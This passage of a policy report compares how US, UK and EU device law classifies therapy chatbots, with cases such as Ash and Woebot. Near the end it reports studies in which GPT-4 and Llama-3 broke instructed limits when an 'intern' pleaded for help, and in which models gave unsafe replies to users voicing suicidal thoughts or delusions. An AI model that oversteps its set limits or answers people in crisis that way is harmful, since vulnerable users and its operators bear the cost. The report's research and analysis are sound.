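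The result is odd, since Class I is meant for the lowest risks. The rules base a treatment's risk on the energy it delivers, which makes sense for a laser or an electrical stimulator. But the main danger of a generative chatbot is what it might write to someone who is suicidal, and Rules 9, 10 and 12 don't cover that. A chatbot for mild worry and one for severe depression fall into the same class.

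### Direct diagnosis

A chatbot moves up to Class IIa if it also diagnoses. The MHRA considers a device to allow direct diagnosis if it provides the diagnosis by itself, if it supplies decisive information for one, or if the company claims it can do or support a clinician's diagnostic work. For products that lay people use, an "indicative" diagnosis may be enough. A chatbot that tells users they probably have depression could therefore need review by an outside body, even if it adds that only a doctor can confirm this.

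Probabilities can count as decisive information too. The MHRA describes software that collects patient information, uses AI to estimate the likelihood of various conditions, and reports the results to clinicians, who rely on them to triage patients and choose treatment. This software belongs in Class IIa. A manufacturer who disagrees must obtain evidence before sale that clinicians do not treat the output as decisive, and must keep checking this afterwards. The MHRA suggests designing the software so that clinicians must record what else they relied on. Actual use therefore affects a product's class as well as whether it is a device.

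Companies can certify a chatbot themselves if it delivers exercises, teaches skills or talks people through their problems, and does not diagnose. They generally cannot do so for chatbots that check symptoms or sort patients for a clinic. The hardest chatbot to classify is one that provides treatment and also checks for signs of crisis, as any responsible product for depressed people should. The MHRA lists risk assessment among its examples of diagnostic tasks, but it gives no example of a chatbot that combines treatment with crisis detection. If clinicians relied on the chatbot's warnings to decide on care, it would be safer to assume the chatbot is Class IIa, so adding this safety feature could bring a company more scrutiny.

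A generative chatbot that its maker intends only for treatment may still answer "yes, that sounds like depression" when a user asks. The MHRA does not address such unplanned diagnoses. A company that wants its chatbot to stay in Class I would be wise to test for them and train the model to avoid them.

The law still requires a company that self-certifies to have evidence of safety and effectiveness, assess the risks, register with the MHRA and monitor the product after launch. NHS buyers may impose further checks. But nobody outside the company has to examine the evidence before patients use the product.

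In practice, the Class I route is also open to fewer chatbots than the rules suggest. Many app stores treat the United Kingdom as one market, so the MHRA warns that a device sold through them has to satisfy the rules of both Great Britain and Northern Ireland. Under the European rules that apply in Northern Ireland, almost all mental health software that counts as a device is in Class IIa or higher. The Class I route is therefore most useful to a company that supplies its chatbot outside those stores, for example through a website open only to customers in Great Britain or directly to an NHS service in England.

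### The three labels under British rules

The example chatbot has high functionality under every label because it closely matches Function 24. Its CBT exercises also count as a clinical task. Whether it is a device depends only on its target.

Label A ("helps you unwind") names no target, so the chatbot is not a device as long as nothing else suggests a clinical use. But the company's position is less secure than in the United States. If family doctors start recommending the chatbot to patients with depression and the company does nothing, the MHRA can infer a medical purpose even though the company has never mentioned depression. The company should find out who recommends its product and be ready either to discourage them or to accept device regulation.

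Label B ("for low mood") is much less ambiguous under UK rules than under American law, because the MHRA discusses this phrase. A product for low mood has a clinical target if one can infer that its users could include people with a diagnosis or with symptoms at a diagnosable level. "Could include" is a low threshold, and the label excludes nobody. The chatbot is therefore probably a device unless the company restricts it to low mood below the clinical level, and its advertising and questionnaires match that restriction. As a device, it would be in Class I if it does not diagnose.

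Label C ("treats major depressive disorder") is enough to make the chatbot a device, since it names both the task and the condition. On the reading above, this chatbot would also be in Class I. The company could self-certify it in Great Britain, but in the United States it should expect to make a De Novo request supported by a clinical trial. The company would still need evidence in Great Britain that the chatbot treats depression, but a British reviewer might see that evidence only if something went wrong, while an American reviewer would examine it before launch.

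So the company has a strong reason to care whether British officials see its product as A or B, but much less reason to care whether they see it as B or C. A bolder claim requires better evidence but does not by itself require review by an outsider.

### Reform

The UK government is replacing the 2002 regulations, but the MHRA is still developing the rules for classifying software. When the government consulted on a definition of "software" for the new regime, some respondents called it too vague and others wanted to use existing international definitions instead.

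The most detailed proposals come from the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, an independent advisory body that the MHRA set up in September 2025. It gathered evidence from more than 12,000 people and published its recommendations on 10 September 2026, according to the MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026). HTN reports that the Commission found many AI products are self-declared Class I devices, which leaves their risks and benefits to patients poorly understood, and that some may need more oversight before anyone uses them. The UK government's *AI Airlock Scope of Intended Purpose Simulation Report* describes TORTUS, a language-model tool for recording consultations, as a self-declared Class I device.

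The Commission wants a clearer definition of a medical device and a new classification system that accounts for clinical risk and changes over a product's life. Depending on how officials draft it, such a system could classify a chatbot for severe depression differently from one for mild worry. The MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations* (2026) records that the government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October 2026. The current rules remain in force until new regulations replace them.

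The Commission also recommends staged authorisation, which the MHRA compares to the L-plates on a learner driver's car. A new AI model would first be used under close supervision and would get fuller authorisation if it performed well. HTN's account suggests that the supervised stage would often take place through healthcare providers able to manage the risks. That suits a hospital tool better than a chatbot that people download at home, where no clinician is supervising. However, the commissioners did discuss post-launch oversight of AI systems sold directly to consumers, according to minutes of the National AI Commission's third meeting.

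The project that produced the mental health guidance has entered a second phase, which runs from May 2026 to autumn 2028. Wellcome, a charitable foundation, is providing £2 million. The MHRA plans to set up an "AI airlock" for mental health products, a scheme in which companies can test new tools with the regulator before they are used more widely in the NHS. The agency has also sponsored a British standard for clinical studies of these products, which covers topics such as control groups, safety measures and length of follow-up. It expects the standard to be published in early 2027.

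The project also looks at the Yellow Card scheme, through which patients and clinicians report problems with medicines and devices. Research cited by the MHRA suggests that many people do not realise the scheme covers digital mental health tools. Where a company has certified its own chatbot, these reports may be the first safety information the regulator receives from anyone outside the company.

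## How European Union law classifies the same chatbot

A company can probably self-certify the example chatbot in Great Britain even if it claims on the label that the chatbot treats major depression, but the same claim normally requires an outside review in the European Union. The British regulations still implement older European directives, which the Union has since replaced with the Medical Device Regulation, Regulation (EU) 2017/745. The new regulation contains a classification rule specifically for software.

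### Device and intended purpose

Article 2 of the Regulation defines a medical device as an instrument, appliance, software or other article that its manufacturer intends for a medical purpose in human beings. The relevant purposes for a chatbot are the diagnosis, prevention, monitoring, prediction, prognosis, treatment and alleviation of disease. The older directive did not include prediction or prognosis. Because the Regulation does, a program that forecasts a relapse but offers no help falls within the European definition. The MHRA works from the older wording and lists prediction among its examples of diagnosis.

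The same article defines intended purpose as the use the manufacturer specifies on the label, in the instructions, in "promotional or sales materials or statements", and in the clinical evaluation (the manufacturer's own assessment of the clinical evidence). The definition does not mention the product's design, its distribution or what customers do with it, all of which can count as evidence in the United States.

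An advertisement can therefore make a wellness app a medical device, but a family doctor's recommendation is not on the list. The MHRA nevertheless treats recommendations by NHS services as a sign of medical purpose, and its guidance also covers Northern Ireland, where the European definition applies. An authority in a member state could read that definition more narrowly.

### Five steps to qualification

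The main guide to these definitions for software is MDCG 2019-11, by the Medical Device Coordination Group, in which every member state has a representative. The guide is not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle what the law means. But the Johner Institute, a consultancy for makers of medical devices, points out that the Court has cited an earlier guideline of this kind in a ruling.

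The group's first revision came out on 17 June 2025, according to the European Commission's *Update MDCG 2019-11 rev.1* (2025). OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2019-11* (2026), an explainer for software companies, calls the changes modest. The group kept the steps for deciding what counts as a device, stressed the importance of a clear intended purpose, and added examples, including software intended for treatment.

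MDCG's *Guidance on Qualification and Classification of Software in Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2025), a draft of the revision from May 2025, sets out five steps:

1. Is the product software, meaning a set of instructions that processes input data and creates output data?
2. Is it an accessory to a device, or does it control or influence a hardware device? If so, it follows the rules for accessories or for that device.
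3. Does it do more with data than store, archive, communicate or simply search it?
4. Does it do this for the benefit of individual patients?
5. Does it have a medical purpose under Article 2?

The example chatbot passes the first four steps because it is software, does not control hardware, composes its own replies and addresses them to one person. A program that pooled thousands of conversations to study loneliness in a city would stop at the fourth step. For the example chatbot, only the fifth step depends on the label.

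The group emphasises that the risk of harm does not affect any of these steps. The European guidance has no equivalent of the FDA's enforcement discretion, so whether an app is a device depends on whether it has a medical purpose, however harmless or dangerous it is.

Several treatment examples in the May 2025 draft resemble a therapeutic chatbot. One is software "intended to assess, monitor, and manage depression". It asks patients about their mood, symptoms and activities, then selects exercises and videos to reduce each patient's symptoms. Another treats post-traumatic stress disorder by immersing patients in virtual versions of situations they fear. A third helps people with schizophrenia through daily surveys and modules on topics such as sleep and coping with voices. None of these is a chatbot, but replacing the depression program's menu of exercises with a conversation would not change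 its purpose.

### Rule 11 clause by clause

Once software qualifies as a device, the manufacturer looks for its class in Annex VIII of the Regulation. Rule 11 has three parts:

- Software that provides "information which is used to take decisions with diagnosis or therapeutic purposes" is in Class IIa. It moves to Class IIb if those decisions may cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or a surgical intervention, and to Class III if they may cause death or an irreversible deterioration.
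- Software for monitoring physiological processes is in Class IIa. It moves to Class IIb if it monitors vital signs, such as breathing, whose changes could put the patient in immediate danger.
- All other software is in Class I.

Rule 11 classifies software by what could happen if someone acts on bad information, whereas the British rules focus on energy. The MDCG explains that software often exchanges no energy with the patient and that its main danger is wrong, incomplete or late information.

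Taken literally, the first part would put a great deal of software in Class III, since many medical decisions may cause death if they go badly enough. The group softens this by asking whether decisions based on wrong information are "reasonably likely" to have such an impact. It also offers an indicative grid, adapted from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a voluntary group of regulators. The grid combines the patient's condition with the importance of the software's output:

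| Patient's condition | Software treats or diagnoses | Software drives clinical management | Software informs clinical management |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Class III | Class IIb | Class IIa |
| Serious | Class IIb | Class IIa | Class IIa |
| Not serious | Class IIa | Class IIa | Class IIa |

The group considers depression a serious condition. In one of its examples, it puts software that scores depression from a patient's symptoms in Class IIb because the software makes a diagnosis. By the same logic, software that treats depression would also be in Class IIb.

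The risk of suicide makes this less certain. Severe depression can be fatal, and a harmful chatbot reply could contribute to a death. A cautious reviewer could therefore regard the condition of suicidal patients as critical and put a chatbot for them in Class III. The group's examples do not address this case.

### Information or treatment

The first part of Rule 11 clearly applies to a program that tells a doctor which treatment to choose, but it is harder to apply to a chatbot that delivers the treatment. When the example chatbot helps someone test the thought that everybody dislikes them, the conversation is the therapy, and it may not inform any decision about diagnosis or treatment. On a strict reading, the chatbot would count as "other software" and fall into Class I.

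The Johner Institute supports this reading. It argues that apps that deliver treatment do not inform a decision, because someone has already decided on the treatment. Its examples include programs for pelvic floor exercises and for practising new behaviour in addiction. The Institute's rule of thumb is that software belongs in Class I if only patients use it and it does not monitor physiological processes. The exception is software that gives patients a decision doctors normally make, such as which drug to take and how much.

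The MDCG reads the rule much more broadly. In its view, the phrase about information and decisions describes "in very general terms" how all medical device software works, so the first part generally applies to any software with a medical purpose. The MHRA adopts this reading in section 8.2 of its mental health guidance, so it expects almost all such products to be in Class IIa or above under European rules.

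The broad reading fits the text poorly because it leaves very little for the words "all other software" to cover, though the MDCG draft gives two examples of Class I software. One calculates whether a woman is fertile on a given day, to help her conceive, and the other turns symbols into speech for people with communication disorders. The speech app is an awkward example for the group because it helps with a disability directly, much as a chatbot delivers therapy directly.

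But the strict reading leads to worse results, because a program that delivered exposure therapy to traumatised patients could avoid the outside review required of one that only suggested the therapy to a psychiatrist. The strict reading also fits poorly with the international framework that Rule 11 is meant to reflect, which groups software that treats patients with software that diagnoses them.

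The Johner Institute accepts that Rule 11 has a gap that could let risky software into Class I. But it argues that manufacturers should not use Class I for software that is reasonably likely to cause more than minor harm, and a generative chatbot for major depression would probably be excluded on that basis.

A generative chatbot also does more than carry out a decision that someone has already made. The example chatbot chooses which thought to examine and which activity to suggest for tomorrow, and the user acts on these suggestions. One could fairly call the suggestions information used to make small therapeutic decisions. The case for Class I is stronger for a fixed course of exercises prescribed by a doctor than for a chatbot that works out the next step as it goes.

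It is therefore safer for a company to plan around the broad reading. OpenRegulatory calls Class I "a small residual category" in practice and warns software makers that they can rarely make the case that their product belongs in it.

### Therapy with built-in diagnosis

Rule 22 could put a therapeutic chatbot in Class III whatever the best reading of Rule 11, because when several rules apply to a device, the strictest one decides its class. Rule 22 covers therapeutic devices with a built-in diagnostic function that "significantly determines the patient management by the device". One of its examples is the automated external defibrillator, which analyses a patient's heart rhythm before giving a shock.

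The MDCG applies the rule to cognitive therapy software. Software that adapts its treatment of depression to its own diagnostic feedback belongs in Class III. If a specialist reviews the software's results and decides on the therapy, the software belongs in Class IIa, even if it has the same questions and exercises. Officials can check from the product's design whether a specialist chooses the therapy, without deciding whether software is capable of clinical judgement.

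It is unclear how the rule applies to a generative chatbot. Every reply depends on what the user has just written, so the chatbot is constantly adapting. But noticing that someone sounds tired and suggesting a shorter exercise is hardly a diagnosis. The argument for Class III is much stronger if the chatbot gives a PHQ-9 questionnaire every week and changes the programme when the score rises. The depression software among the draft's treatment examples seems close to this, because it selects exercises based on patients' answers about their symptoms. The group treats it as a device but does not assign it a class.

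Crisis detection raises the same problem as under the British rules, with more at stake. Suppose a chatbot stops the exercise and shows a helpline number when it detects a suicidal message. If a notified body (an outside assessment body) considered this a diagnostic function that determines the user's care, the product would be in Class III. The MHRA lists Rule 22 among the European rules most relevant to mental health products but does not explain how it applies to chatbots. A company that supplies clinics could avoid the problem by leaving changes in treatment to a clinician, but when users download the app at home, there is usually no clinician involved.

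### The link to the AI Act

The device class also determines whether the chatbot is "high-risk" under the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689. Under Article 6(1), an AI system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, covered by a law listed in Annex I, and that law requires a third party to assess the product before sale. The Medical Device Regulation is one of the listed laws.

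A generative chatbot in Class IIa, IIb or III meets both conditions because a notified body has to assess it. A Class I chatbot does not become high-risk by this route. A company that successfully argues that Rule 11 puts its chatbot in Class I would therefore avoid both the notified body's assessment and the high-risk duties.

Those duties include managing risks, controlling the quality of training data, keeping logs and designing the system for human oversight. Device law already requires some of this. Human oversight may be the hardest duty to meet for a chatbot that people use alone at night. The Act applies only to AI systems, so a scripted program in which people wrote every branch may be a Class IIa device without being high-risk AI. The Act's rules for general-purpose models and its duty to tell people that they are talking to a machine apply whether or not the chatbot is a medical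 device.

The high-risk duties do not apply yet because the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation, postponed them. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review. Leaseurope, a European trade association, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for "stand-alone" high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for systems "embedded in products". "Stand-alone" here means high-risk because of a use listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring or credit assessment. The August 2028 date applies to a chatbot whose high-risk status comes from device law, even if it stands alone in the ordinary sense.

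### The proposal to revise the device rules

The European Commission wants to loosen the classification of software. Its December 2025 *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* aims to simplify device law and make it less burdensome. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2025), the proposal would change Rule 11 and some other rules so that certain products, including software, fall into lower classes. Products that dropped to Class I would no longer need a notified body.

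Manufacturers have pressed for such a change. Bitkom's *Medical devices and in vitro diagnostics* (2026), a position paper from Germany's digital industry association, criticises the current Rule 11 for systematically pushing software into higher classes. The complaint is reasonable for a simple self-management app but weaker for a generative chatbot that treats depression, because the chatbot could do serious harm without anyone noticing.

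The Commission also proposed to loosen the link with the AI Act by moving device law from Section A to Section B of Annex I. The law firm Simmons & Simmons explains in *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation* that the high-risk requirements would then no longer apply to medical devices unless the Commission adopted a further act to apply them. Parliament voted for the move by a large majority on 26 March 2026, as Medical Device Network reported. But in the Digital Omnibus deal of 7 May, Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments, agreed to leave device law in Section A. The law firm Gleiss Lutz concludes that the broad exemption will not go ahead.

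A change to Rule 11 could still take some products out of the high-risk category. Article 6(1) covers only products that require third-party assessment, so a chatbot moved from Class IIa to Class I would lose its high-risk status under that article, even though device law remains in Section A.

The revision of device law is still under negotiation. Parliament's public health committee adopted its position in early December 2026 and largely kept the Commission's proposal, according to *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. *MDR-Reform*, from the industry association Pharma Deutschland, reports that health ministers agreed on the Council's position on 8 December. They did not support the Commission's plan to abolish recertification entirely, so makers of high-risk devices would still have to renew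 their certificates. Parliament and the Council must still agree on a common text, and the current Rule 11 applies until a new one takes effect.

### The three labels under European rules

Under Label A ("helps you unwind"), the chatbot is not a medical device as long as the company does not give it a medical purpose elsewhere. The company should check its website, advertisements and what its sales staff say.

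Label B ("for low mood") may or may not make the chatbot a medical device. The Regulation requires a purpose related to disease, and the mental health examples in the MDCG's draft are conditions such as depression or schizophrenia, not moods. If the company's materials discuss ordinary bad days, the chatbot probably stays outside the Regulation. If they mention depression, or describe low mood as a symptom that the chatbot relieves, it is a device. It would probably fall in Class IIa if the low mood is not serious, and in Class IIb if the materials point to depression. Either class requires assessment by a notified body and makes the chatbot high-risk AI.

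Label C ("treats major depressive disorder") makes the chatbot a device. The MDCG's grid puts it in Class IIb because it treats a serious condition. It could move up to Class III if its own assessments steer the treatment, or if the reviewer gives enough weight to the risk of suicide. The company could cite the Johner Institute's reading to argue for Class I, but an authority would then have to accept that a program for major depression needs no outside review.

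### The three jurisdictions compared

The British column assumes that the chatbot does not diagnose.

| Label | United States | Great Britain | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: "helps you unwind" | Probably not a device | Not a device, unless other facts suggest clinical use | Not a device, unless the manufacturer's materials suggest a medical purpose |
| B: "for low mood" | Unclear: outside the definition, under enforcement discretion or subject to review | Probably a device, in Class I; the company certifies it | Unclear; if a device, Class IIa or IIb, with a notified body |
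| C: "treats major depressive disorder" | Device; probably a De Novo request with a clinical trial | Device, probably in Class I; the company certifies it | Device, probably in Class IIb and possibly in Class III, with a notified body |
| High-risk AI status | None under device law | None under device law | B (if a device) and C, with duties from 2 August 2028 |

The three legal systems reach the same result for Label A but allow different evidence against the company. The European Union allows the narrowest range of evidence because its definition covers only the manufacturer's own materials.

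The results for Label B differ because the MHRA has guidance on the phrase "low mood", while American and European officials must rely on the rest of the evidence. If a chatbot qualifies as a device in the European Union, the company usually goes straight from no device regulation to review by a notified body, without the milder options of self-certification in Britain or enforcement discretion in the United States.

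Under all three systems, the chatbot with Label C is a device, but the rules on who must check it before sale differ. As the MDCG reads Rule 11, classification takes into account the seriousness of depression and the harm a wrong output could do, which the British rules for treatments leave out. Under American law, the route to market depends on both risk and whether a predicate exists, so a first De Novo grant could make it easier to bring later chatbots to market. A first certificate in the European Union would not change the class of later chatbots.

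## Wellness apps and general-purpose chatbots that the purpose test misses

The example chatbot can stay outside device law in all three jurisdictions if it is labeled "helps you unwind", even though it leads users through the same CBT exercises that make it a device under Label C. A depressed person who downloads it may get something close to treatment, but nobody outside the company has checked whether it is safe or works. General-purpose chatbots escape device law even more easily, because their makers don't have to mention health. Most of the argument over these products concerns the United States, where the FDA has a written policy of leaving many wellness products alone.

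### The FDA's wellness policy

The FDA's *General Wellness* (2026), the current policy, replaced a 2019 version on 6 January 2026. Under this nonbinding guidance, the agency does not intend to examine whether a low-risk product that the company intends only for general wellness is a device, or whether it follows the device rules.

The policy allows a company to claim that its product helps with relaxation, stress, self-esteem, mental acuity or sleep, as long as the claim mentions no disease. A company may also link a healthy lifestyle to a chronic disease if the link is generally accepted, but it must say that the product "may help to reduce the risk of" the disease or "may help living well with" it.

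The anxiety examples show how much depends on the wording. A product that "helps treat an anxiety disorder" falls outside the policy. Software that records sleep, work and exercise can fall within it if the company says that tracking them, as part of a healthy lifestyle, may help people live well with anxiety. Someone with an anxiety disorder could reasonably read both claims as offers of help.

A product fails the low-risk condition if it is invasive, implanted, or involves a technology that may endanger people without specific regulatory controls. The FDA's examples include sunlamps, lasers, electrical stimulation of the nervous system and drawing blood from a vein, which are all physical hazards. Its closest example to a chatbot is software that plays music to "soothe and relax", which the FDA does not consider a device. The example chatbot makes much the same claim under Label A, but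 unlike music, it could give a suicidal user bad advice.

The wording on risk is broad enough to cover harmful conversations. The FDA also recommends considering whether it actively regulates products of the same type, and it regulates computerised behavioural therapy as a Class II device. A reviewer could conclude that no chatbot offering CBT is low-risk. The company would reply that the Class II regulation covers only products for psychiatric disorders, so a relaxation app is a different type of product. The dispute about risk would then depend, again, on the app's purpose.

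The low-risk condition may not matter much for software. Covington's *FDA Issues Revised Guidance on General Wellness Products* (2026) explains that other wellness products depend on the FDA's discretion, but software can rely on the statute's healthy-lifestyle exclusion, which does not mention risk. A chatbot that truly has no purpose beyond relaxation therefore seems to be outside the device definition even if its conversations are dangerous.

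One potentially much stricter passage in the guidance disqualifies products whose advertising, user interface or functionality refers to specific diseases or includes guidance meant to direct medical treatment. The passage follows a discussion of wearable sensors and presumably applies mainly to them, since the same document allows claims about living well with anxiety. If it applied to chatbots, few generative ones could comply. Unlike a scripted app, which can avoid naming an illness, a generative chatbot has to either discuss depression or change the subject when a user brings it up.

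The same passage allows a product to suggest that a professional evaluation may be helpful, as long as it does not name a disease or describe the user's results as abnormal. By analogy, a wellness chatbot could advise a user to see a professional but would risk its status by telling the user that they may be depressed.

Label A fits the policy easily. Label B, "for low mood", fits less clearly because the listed functions include stress but not mood. The company could change the label to "for stress" without changing the software.

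### The dispute over Ash

Slingshot AI launched its app Ash as AI designed for therapy, and the app has become the main test of this policy. At the launch in July 2025, Derrick Hull, who leads the company's clinical research, said training on "real therapeutic interactions" allowed Ash to give support "grounded in clinical evidence" (HLTH, 2025). According to Tech Brew (2025), the training data cover dozens of styles of therapy. In November, Hull asked the FDA's advisers to affirm that generative wellness products can remain low-risk under the existing guidance.

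Hull based the case on Ash's safeguards. Slingshot AI tells users on the Ash website that the app "isn't designed to treat, track or diagnose disorders" or to replace professional help. The company also told the advisers that Ash discourages very long conversations, switches to a safer mode when messages suggest high risk, and refers users to crisis services run by people.

Slingshot's slides compared Ash with an unnamed general-purpose chatbot. In one example, a user who has lost a job and a partner asks about the tallest building in a city. The general-purpose chatbot names the building and gives its height, while Ash asks whether the user is safe. In another, the user asks whether the chatbot can act like a therapist. The general-purpose chatbot agrees to teach CBT techniques and rehearse therapy conversations, but says it has no licence. Ash replies that it is not a therapist. Slingshot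 chose the examples, so they illustrate how Ash is supposed to behave but not how often it behaves that way.

Diana Zuckerman, a former therapist who heads the National Center for Health Research, a think tank, told the same meeting that the FDA's distinction between wellness products and mental health devices does not match how people become ill. Zuckerman (2025) argued in *Testimony of Dr. Diana Zuckerman at the FDA Advisory Committee* that common problems such as poor coping skills overlap with conditions that need professional help, and that people, especially adolescents, can move unpredictably from one to the other. A chatbot sold as a wellness product may therefore still be in use after the customer's mental health has become much worse.

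According to the FDA's summary, Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association described a "gray area" of products that people use as mental health tools even though companies market them differently. Wright wanted stronger evidence requirements and a public list of FDA-cleared tools.

Joe Braidwood, the founder of a competing product, came to share the worry about crises. In late 2025 he closed Yara AI, a wellness chatbot built with advice from mental health experts. *AI Mental Health App Shuts Down, Citing Safety Concerns* (Behavioral Health Business, 2025) quotes him as saying that AI becomes "Not just inadequate. Dangerous" when someone truly vulnerable reaches out. This is one founder's judgement and not evidence of how well Ash handles a crisis, but it undermines the assumption that a wellness label keeps vulnerable people away.

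When an adviser asked how Slingshot separates wellness from medical use, Hull pointed to repeated disclosures before and during use. Disclosures help people who read them and realise that they need more than the app can offer. Zuckerman doubted that patients who have refused a human therapist would carefully read and remember the warnings on a device's label, and the same doubt applies to a wellness app's disclosures.

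Slingshot's evidence makes its legal position harder to defend. According to ClearHealthCosts (2026), a study of 300 users, conducted with New York University researchers, found that symptoms of anxiety and depression improved, as did loneliness. The slides for the FDA's advisers listed only social benefits from the company's work with the university. For example, 72% of users became less lonely over ten weeks, and 75% felt more connected. The slides gave no figures for people who did not use Ash. Depression and stress often ease without treatment, which is why Zuckerman wanted control groups. Aguilar (2025) reported in *Therapy chatbot study lands with a thud* that the study was poorly received. Better evidence would help Slingshot show that Ash works, but advertising relief from depression makes Ash look more like a device.

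In the United Kingdom, however, the company told users in January 2026 that Ash would no longer be available because it might break the rules. Aguilar (2026) explained that British rules make it hard for products that claim a wellness purpose to avoid being classed as devices. In the MHRA's sixth worked example, promotion or regular recommendations by clinicians can outweigh a wellbeing label.

Slingshot then surveyed its former users and found that 27% had turned to general-purpose AI and 26% had no support at all, according to slides by Megan Coder, a vice president of the Society for Digital Mental Health. Slingshot has an obvious interest in these figures, but they support its best argument, that removing a specialised app may send people to products with fewer safeguards. This is a good reason to make review cheaper and faster. It doesn't show that Ash is low-risk, and a regulator could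 test a company's promise to redirect people in crisis.

### Why Woebot closed

Woebot Health, which had tried to work with the FDA, withdrew its app on 30 June 2025. *What a therapy bot shutdown says about AI regulation* (Aguilar, 2025) reported that the company's founder, Alison Darcy, blamed the cost and difficulty of meeting the FDA's requirements for marketing authorisation. These requirements were a problem even before the company began working out how to add generative AI, which made matters worse because the FDA had not explained how developers should test products based on large language models. Darcy told STAT that AI was moving faster than the agency could regulate it (*Why a pioneering therapy chatbot shut down*, 2025).

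In 2021 the FDA gave Woebot's program for postpartum depression "breakthrough" status, which brings closer contact with reviewers and priority in review, according to HLTH's *Woebot Health Is Shutting Down Its App* (2025). In 2024 the agency cleared another company's program for the same condition, MamaLift Plus. Software without generative AI could therefore get through review, but Woebot Health was unwilling or unable to pay the cost. Darcy's account is also a founder's explanation of a commercial failure, and weak demand or a lack of insurance payments may have contributed.

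Even so, the closure shows that the boundary favours products whose makers don't seek authorisation. Woebot was scripted and its maker pursued authorisation, while Ash composes its own replies and remains on sale in the United States as a wellness product. Darcy kept a team of nine to build something new, this time avoiding the FDA.

### General-purpose chatbots as therapists

People who can't get a specialised app or don't want one can use ChatGPT. OpenAI estimates that more than a million ChatGPT users a week show signs of suicidal planning or intent. Coder cites an April 2026 Bipartisan Policy Center publication on why people use digital tools. Nearly 70% of respondents said that using them felt more comfortable than speaking to someone directly, and half said that the tools were more affordable.

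The makers of general-purpose models tell users not to rely on them for clinical decisions, which usually keeps the models outside device law. OpenAI came closer to being covered by that law in January 2026 with ChatGPT Health, which helps users understand test results and prepare for appointments, and can draw on their health records. OpenAI states that the product is "not intended for diagnosis or treatment". It launched ChatGPT Health in the United States but held it back from the UK and the EU until it had worked through additional compliance measures, according to Pye (2026), in *ChatGPT Health likely to be regulated as 'medical device' in the UK*.

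A disclaimer describes what the company wants the model to do, but the model may do something else. Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2025), in *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output*, tested whether instructions could keep GPT-4 and Llama-3 within the limits for software that is not a medical device. They told the models to act as a decision support tool in a doctor's office. The models were allowed to support a health professional's judgement but must not replace it, for example by ordering a specific treatment in an emergency.

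The team used five scenarios, from cardiology, family medicine, immunology, neurology and psychiatry. In each, they asked about preventive care, then about an emergency, and finally pleaded for help while posing as an intern who did not know what to do. They ran every scenario five times on each model, then repeated the test with 48 examples from FDA guidance added to the instructions. The table shows the share of final replies that broke the limits.

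| Request | GPT-4 | Llama-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Preventive care | 0% | 0% |
| Emergency, with or without the 48 examples | 100% | 52% |
| Intern's plea, without the examples | 80% | 36% |
| Intern's plea, with the examples | 68% | 76% |

The plea was meant to trick the models into breaking the rules, but GPT-4 broke them more often when the researchers simply described an emergency. The study found output that resembles a device's, but all the advice was clinically appropriate, so the study does not show that such output harms patients. It also has limited bearing on therapy, because the psychiatric emergency was an opioid overdose and the limits set for the models came from rules for software that advises professionals.

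In *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses*, Moore, Grabb and colleagues (2025) looked for harm in mental health conversations. They first listed what makes good therapy, based on ten professional guidelines and manuals, and gave the models this list as instructions to help them perform at their best.

Moore and colleagues gave the models 72 short descriptions of people with depression, schizophrenia, alcohol dependence or everyday troubles, then asked questions such as whether they would work closely with the person or live next door. GPT-4o gave stigmatising answers 38% of the time and the largest Llama 3.1 model 75%, but no model did so for everyday troubles. This is weak evidence about therapy, because a language model cannot live next door to anyone and, as Moore and colleagues acknowledge, survey answers may not predict other behaviour.

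In the second, more informative experiment, a psychiatrist on the team wrote ten messages suggesting suicidal thoughts, delusions, hallucinations, mania or obsessive-compulsive behaviour. In one message, a user who has just lost a job asks about tall bridges, and a safe reply does not name any. The researchers also placed the messages inside transcripts of real therapy sessions. GPT-4o and the Llama 3.1 models replied appropriately less than 80% of the time overall, compared with 93% for a group of 16 human therapists. The models replied appropriately to suicidal thoughts about 80% of the time, but GPT-4o and the largest Llama model did so only about 45% of the time for delusions, often because they failed to correct a user who claimed to be dead.

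Five commercial chatbots that offered therapy or emotional support (Ash was not among them) did worse than GPT-4o, and about half of their replies were appropriate. The estimate is rough because the researchers had only ten replies from each chatbot, but it counts against the assumption that a chatbot sold for therapy must be safer than a general one.

All these models date from 2024 or earlier, and developers have since replaced them several times. Llama 2 did much worse than its successors, so newer models may well have improved further, and the 2024 failure rates are not a reliable guide to the models of late 2026. In January 2026, two consumer groups tested five therapist characters on Character.AI. Several encouraged negative attitudes towards medical professionals and gave potentially harmful advice, according to the Consumer Federation of America's *New Report Highlights Mental Health,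 Privacy Risks of AI Therapy Chatbots* (2026). Users create such characters for role-play, so this result is weak evidence about the leading general assistants.

### Proposed repairs and what they would catch by mistake

In *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices* (Petrie-Flom Center, 2026), Quincy Martin and Alex Peile argue that the FDA could already treat ChatGPT Health as a device because, under 21 CFR 801.4, design and known use can be evidence of intent. People will predictably ask ChatGPT Health what is wrong with them. If OpenAI does not build in guardrails against this, Martin and Peile say, the omission is a deliberate part of the design.

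The argument goes further than the rule, which lets the FDA consider such evidence but does not make it decisive. Search engines don't stop people from looking up their symptoms either. Martin and Peile distinguish chatbots from medical websites because chatbots tailor their answers to the user's records, but that distinction would still cover any general assistant that stores what its user has mentioned about their health.

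A regulator would also have to decide how much mental health use makes a chatbot a medical device. Suicidal people are too small a share of ChatGPT's users to make it look like a mental health product, but there are more of them than any clinic could see. OpenAI chose to publish its estimate of this use, but other companies might stop measuring it if regulators could use the results to classify their products as devices.

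A rule based on foreseeable use would hold companies responsible for uses they could predict, whether or not they wanted or knew about them. Sneha Dave, who runs the patient organisation Generation Patient, asked the FDA to regulate AI companions as devices because young people with chronic conditions use them as mental health support. The rule would cover those companions, but also interactive fiction and probably any chatbot that is pleasant to talk to, because lonely people will foreseeably confide in it.

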